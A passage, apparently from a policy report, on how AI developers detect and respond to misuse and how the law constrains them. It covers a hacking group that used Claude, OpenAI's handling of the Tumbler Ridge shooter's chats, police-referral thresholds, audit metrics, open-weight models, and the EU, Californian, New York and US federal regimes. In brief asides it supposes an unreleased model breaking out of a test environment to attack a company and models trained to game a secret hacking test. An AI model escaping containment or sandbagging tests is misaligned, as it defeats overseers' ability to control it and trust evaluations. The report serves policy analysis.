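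Anthropic does not say when the operation began or when it banned the accounts. Microsoft (2026), which investigated the hotel attacks separately, traces the group's AI-assisted operations back to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May. It described the campaign that included both as still ongoing on July 31, so the operation lasted at least five months. Microsoft does not name the AI models involved, so Claude may have helped for only part of that time.

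Neither company explains what exposed the group, though Anthropic credits a tip or its own detection in many of its other cases. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and the security firm ReliaQuest had published findings on part of the campaign eight days before Microsoft did. The first warning could have come from a classifier, a hotel or another company. An auditor should ask which it was, because a developer that first heard about such a group from Microsoft may have a serious gap in its monitoring.

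The two accounts support each other. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found a spying program that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". The companies worked together, so the accounts are not fully independent, but few cases of AI misuse have this much outside support.

A ban would have stopped the group from using Claude to rebuild the malware. But it could not have recovered the stolen email or removed malware from victims' computers, and the group could have used another company's model instead. Microsoft published signs of infection and advice on protection, which probably did more for people already affected. Those signs may not stay useful for long against a group that can rebuild its tools automatically.

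This case would be much easier to judge if outsiders knew the dates of the first misuse, the first alert, the ban and the first warning to a victim. They could then see how much the group stole after Anthropic had reason to suspect it. Anthropic needs better detectors if most of the thefts came before the first alert, and more investigators if most came afterwards.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

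In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a Canadian user's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact the police, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported. About a dozen employees reviewed the case and some wanted to call them, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

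On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant, and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's rule had been to report users who posed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in June 2025. That may well be true, since the attack came eight months later. But people may talk to a chatbot long before they have a plan or a date for an attack, so a test of imminence will miss many of them.

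The shooter had opened another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. OpenAI found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

OpenAI has since told a court in its defence that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Based on these figures, the guardrails seem to have often worked, but 1,800 refusals to one person are also a strong reason for a human to take another look. It is unclear how many of the refusals came after the ban.

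OpenAI's own rules were the first to change. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

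OpenAI had begun revising its criteria some months before O'Leary wrote, and so before the shooting. She does not mention any review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. A developer that lowers its threshold for reporting users should review its recent bans, because the people it would now report may still be dangerous.

On October 30, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats.

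British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police, a claim based on whistleblowers' accounts in the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). It also says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

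OpenAI asked the court on December 7 to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, it has no duty to warn. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Days before OpenAI's motion, a judge refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may be able to judge how clear the warning signs were.

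### Privacy and false accusation

Reporting everyone who talks about violence, a tempting response to Tumbler Ridge, would probably flag mostly people who would never attack anyone. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and five of them will later attack someone. Its reviewers refer the 800 most worrying cases to the police, about as many as OpenAI's recent rate would produce in a year, and these include four of the five. Even with this selection, 199 of every 200 people referred would never have attacked anyone.

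If the developer refers all 10,000 instead, it catches the fifth attacker but reports another 9,199 people who would have hurt nobody. The police would have less time for each case and might miss someone they would otherwise have stopped.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A referral doesn't have to lead to a visit from armed officers, and police can often check quietly whether someone has a weapon or a record of threats. But OpenAI was right to worry that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Users who expect to be reported to the police may also stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can't steer them towards help.

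A sensible policy would have an expert read the whole conversation history before a referral, and would send the police only what they need to assess the danger. It would also include a response between a ban and a police report, because a ban alone only removes the person from the developer's view, and in this case it failed to do that. OpenAI says it is working with experts in violence prevention on earlier interventions.

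Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no logs. They may be hospitals or law firms with good reasons for using it. But the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used such a service to hide its users' questions. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers used ordinary accounts for their own work. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that kept no logs.

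Real-time filters can still work for customers whose conversations aren't stored, but investigators can't go back and look for a pattern. A developer could compromise by deleting ordinary conversations immediately and keeping flagged ones for 30 days. For biology, Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to provide its models safely. Customers who can't accept any retention could use the same service without its most dangerous abilities.

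### Measures an outsider could ask for

Case reports show what investigators found but not how well they usually do. An auditor could ask for these figures:

| Measure | What it would reveal | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first misuse to first alert, and from alert to ban | Whether detection or investigation is too slow | Dates for some of Anthropic's cases, but no typical time |
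| Share of banned users who return | Whether bans work | Individual examples from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Harm before the ban | What slow detection costs | Victims or stolen records in selected cases |
| Police referrals by type and result | Whether the threshold is sensible | One quarterly total from OpenAI |
| Bans reversed on appeal | How often the developer accuses innocent people | No figure in Anthropic's September report or OpenAI's October announcement |

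No developer appears to publish the first two as regular statistics. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, which would be a good place to start publishing them.

OpenAI already publishes some related numbers. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months, when OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. These figures count requests from police to OpenAI, so they do not show how often OpenAI should have contacted the police. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, so it can count and publish referrals when it has an established system for making them.

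Time to detection can mislead because a developer can measure it only for the misuse it catches. A developer that finds easy cases within a day but never finds the hard ones will look excellent. Outside testers could estimate how much misuse is missed by opening accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, with the agreement of a few senior people at the company. If they open 40 accounts and investigators find 30, the miss rate is 25%. The testers could then try to return after each ban. If they have working replacements for 12 of the 30 banned accounts a month later, the return rate is 40%.

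These figures would also need context, because a developer that looks harder will find more misuse, more returning users and more victims. Its figures may therefore worsen even when its work is improving. Tests with planted accounts avoid much of this problem, because the testers know in advance how much misuse there is to find.

### What remains possible for open-weight models

The developer of a downloaded model cannot search users' conversations or ban their accounts. Some of the people Anthropic caught were already prepared for a ban. The Yemeni group had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude, and a Chinese researcher working on software for attacking air defences ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

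A model repository can still remove copies whose guardrails someone has stripped out, ban people who keep uploading them, and tell other repositories what to look for. It could also preserve upload records for investigators and publish how long it takes to act on a report. But it cannot see what people do with a model after they download it, so its work mainly makes dangerous copies harder to find.

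Inference providers can do nearly everything to detect and respond to misuse that a developer hosting its own model can, so they should be able to link accounts, investigate patterns and answer an urgent call from the police at night. Many may not be ready. When UK AISI's testers used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service to attack simulated networks, the service apparently did not stop them. Small providers could share detection tools and investigators instead of each having their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces a shared tool for detecting abuse material.

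Routing services, which pass a customer's requests to models from several companies, could help address misuse by people who move between providers. A routing service can detect when a customer resends a refused request to another company's model, which no single developer can do. Developers could require routing services to monitor for this as a condition of offering their models.

Many models run on machines that no provider monitors. *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes an investigation by the security groups SentinelLABS and Censys. They counted publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models on one's own hardware. A little over 30% were in China. Many owners probably don't realise that strangers can use their machines, so a criminal could run a model on someone else's computer and the owner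 could be blamed. Hosting companies and internet providers can warn the owners, and most owners could fix the problem by blocking outside connections.

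## Legal duties and outside checks on release

Developers take most precautions against misuse because they choose to or have promised to. How much the law adds depends on where they offer their models. The European Union requires testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models, and can fine developers that don't comply. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments, although one of its orders took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

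### The EU AI Act

The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models capable enough, and used widely enough, to damage public health, safety or security on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- test it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
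- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity

Article 55 does not define "adequate", set a limit on the remaining risk, or require outside testers. Recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory notes, calls for testing before a model's first release but allows either internal or independent testers, "as appropriate". A company could therefore meet the duty using only its own staff.

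The Act is also unclear about how far its duties apply before launch. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. If an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and attacked a real company, lawyers could argue either way about whether the developer had to report it.

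### The code of practice

Developers can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but a developer that doesn't follow it must convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

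The code asks for a written framework much like the ones the largest developers already publish. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached, which gives regulators some warning. Before release, it does a full risk assessment. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds protections and assesses the model again. The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't need the Commission's approval.

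The AI Office may have little time to object. A developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For example, a developer that notifies the Commission at the start of February 2027 and plans to launch on March 1 could finalise its framework on February 15 and hand it over on February 22, leaving officials a week to read it. They could not run a serious test in that time, so a launch going ahead without the AI Office's objection is no evidence that the model is safe.

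After launch, the code still requires the developer to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. Incidents with similar models also count, so a serious jailbreak of one company's model could oblige its rivals to check their own.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework to show what a developer might submit. The sample sets a security goal of at least RAND's SL3 and includes independent assessments before and after release. It has no legal force, but it gives an auditor a reasonable idea of what "adequate" could mean.

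### Open weights and enforcement in the EU

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has these duties. A chart in *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, shows exemptions for free open-source models from some of the paperwork, such as technical documentation, but none from the four systemic-risk duties. Moonshot would therefore have to meet those duties if it offered a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro in the EU.

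Some of the Commission's powers work poorly for open-weight models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models nearly all of the law's value comes from the testing it requires before release.

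Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a small developer. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a developer that hides a bad test result risks a fine for doing so.

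The European Commission has since adopted a regulation on how it will carry out evaluations and impose fines. It has held these powers for only a few months, so developers do not yet know how strictly it will use them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report with each new model. The law doesn't require any particular test or passing score.

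SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had been in effect in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to publicly justify the footnote that excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against.

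The law covers a fairly narrow set of harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A truck bombing planned with a chatbot would probably fall outside the definition, and so would the crimes of the extortionists who used Claude, because they chose their own targets and directed the work.

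California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas signatories of the EU code must report a theft of weights within five days. The definition also doesn't cover a customer who talks about shooting people, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

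New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws could face federal opposition. According to the law firm Taft's briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier executive order dealt with state AI regulation and set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. If the task force won in court, a developer that complies only because of state law might become less careful.

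### Federal review before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. For a programme like Glasswing, the government's review would come before vetted partners got access, well ahead of any public launch.

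An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, PPC Land reports. Thirty days is plenty for a hacking test, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took less than a day. It is too short for a laboratory trial with novices like the one in 2025, which took eight weeks. But the classified test covers only hacking, so the shorter window matters less than it would if the order also covered biology.

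Under the order, the review provisions may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive requiring a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This did not conflict with the order, because the department used export controls. But developers deciding whether to join the voluntary review now know that the government can restrict the export of a model it objects to.

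This may be why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a participating developer could also share its model with foreign governments. Sharing with foreign governments matters for safety because the UK AI Security Institute has published some of the most informative tests of American models.

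The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework. Keeping the hacking test secret is sensible because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear.

The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That part is not voluntary, but it applies to criminals, not to the developers whose models they use.

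### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed.

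The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

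An auditor hired on December 31 could therefore wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline it agreed to even if no audit were completed.

Anyone judging one of these audits should ask who chose the auditor and who can dismiss it. They should also ask whether the auditor tested the model with its safeguards off, saw the records of past misuse, and can publish its findings without the company's permission. An auditor that only reads the company's own documents might not notice that a filter was never switched on.

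### The regimes compared

| Regime | Misuse testing | Weight security | Incident reports | Open weights | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, including adversarial testing | Required, at an "adequate" level | Required without undue delay | Covered if the model has systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No set test; large developers must publish their methods and results | Large developers must publish their practices and follow them | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Covered | $1 million per violation |
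| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Within 72 hours | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US order of June 2 | Voluntary, hacking only | No duty | No duty | Unclear | None |
| White House accord | Promised monitoring and audits | Not among the four layers | To the company's own board | No separate rule | None |

Of these, only the EU both requires testing and can demand access to the model to check the results. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its promises, but has little to enforce if the developer promised little. The federal measures depend on companies agreeing to take part. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon have not signed the accord. Amazon published Ergo's weights two days before the signatories agreed on their deadlines.

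### Export controls after publication

China proposed its own restrictions in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. The stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

It is unclear whether the draft would cover general models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is mainly a tool for ordinary work but is also good at hacking. If the final rules apply only to products built for hacking, Chinese developers could go on publishing such general models. If the rules cover any model capable of hacking, and treat putting weights online as an export, they could end the publication of China's best models. The draft was still open for comment in late October.

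Export controls do much less once weights are public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints". For a very large model, the most promising chokepoint is probably the computing power needed to run it. A government could restrict sales of advanced chips to inference providers that refuse to check their customers, though this would do nothing about models small enough to run on a home computer.

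Regulators may also be able to control a model's spread before its weights are published, while one company still holds the only copies. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

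Critics doubt that export controls suit open models. An article in Just Security argues that enforcing them would require developers to check who is downloading a model, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, since a fraudster in the US who downloads an American model has not exported anything. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the US drop export controls that don't achieve their aims and focus more on the firms that provide access to models.

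This is similar to Khawam's point about chokepoints. A duty on inference providers to vet customers and investigate abuse would also reach the fraudster in Ohio.

Some measures under discussion in Washington would use this chokepoint badly. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Under such a rule, a provider that carefully vetted its customers could be penalized for running Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a careless one running an equally dangerous American model would not be.

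### Terrorism as a missing category

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism complains that governments don't test separately for terrorist misuse. The June order's classified test covers only hacking. CAISI's agreements with the largest American developers cover hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and officials seem to assume that those areas include terrorism. But much of the help terrorists ask for is more ordinary, such as how to avoid surveillance or plan a vehicle attack.

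The EU code has a similar gap. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, taking past incidents into account. A conscientious developer might therefore add conventional terrorism, but nothing guarantees this.

One argument for leaving it out is that these rules are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes, and a chatbot helps less with a knife attack than it might with a biological one. If regulators created a category for every serious crime, developers could end up with a long checklist and less time for the worst dangers.

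But this category would be cheap to add. Hadley's organisation paid for its own pilot benchmark. He wants specialists in terrorism to design the tests. He also thinks a developer should try to remove the safeguards from its own model before publishing the weights, and report what happened. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, so the request is realistic for a large company.

### The case against binding rules

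David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, objected to the draft order with the 90-day review. CGTN (2026) quotes his view that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". Trump gave a similar reason for cancelling the signing, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of its lead, according to PBS. The task force that now oversees the accord has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also aims to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of a Deccan Chronicle article (2026).

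The worry about delay is partly justified. If hosted models are only four months ahead of open-weight ones at hacking, a 90-day review of every release could use up most of that lead, and defenders would also have to wait for the better model. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter of it, and often less, because developers need time for their own checks anyway. OpenAI, for example, took 27 days to release GPT-6 Astra after announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability.

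Rules can also go out of date. If a law passed in 2025 had required developers to test models on a particular simulated network, it would be nearly useless now, because the best models beat AISI's hardest one every time. The EU avoids this by requiring methods that reflect the "state of the art", but developers then have to guess what a regulator will accept. Small companies often can't afford the lawyers that large ones hire to help with this.

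These arguments are stronger against long reviews and rigid tests than against having any legal duty. Requiring companies to report a theft of weights within a few days would not slow a release, and the same is true of a rule against misleading the public about test results, which honest companies already follow. Voluntary commitments also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a rival can skip the expensive tests and launch sooner.

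The same applies to open weights. More than 230 companies and organisations backed Nvidia's open letter against broad restrictions on open models. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should not be exempt from reducing risks. Such a rule should require little of a small company publishing a modest model, while a company about to publish a model that can break into a business network for a few hundred dollars can afford to test it first.
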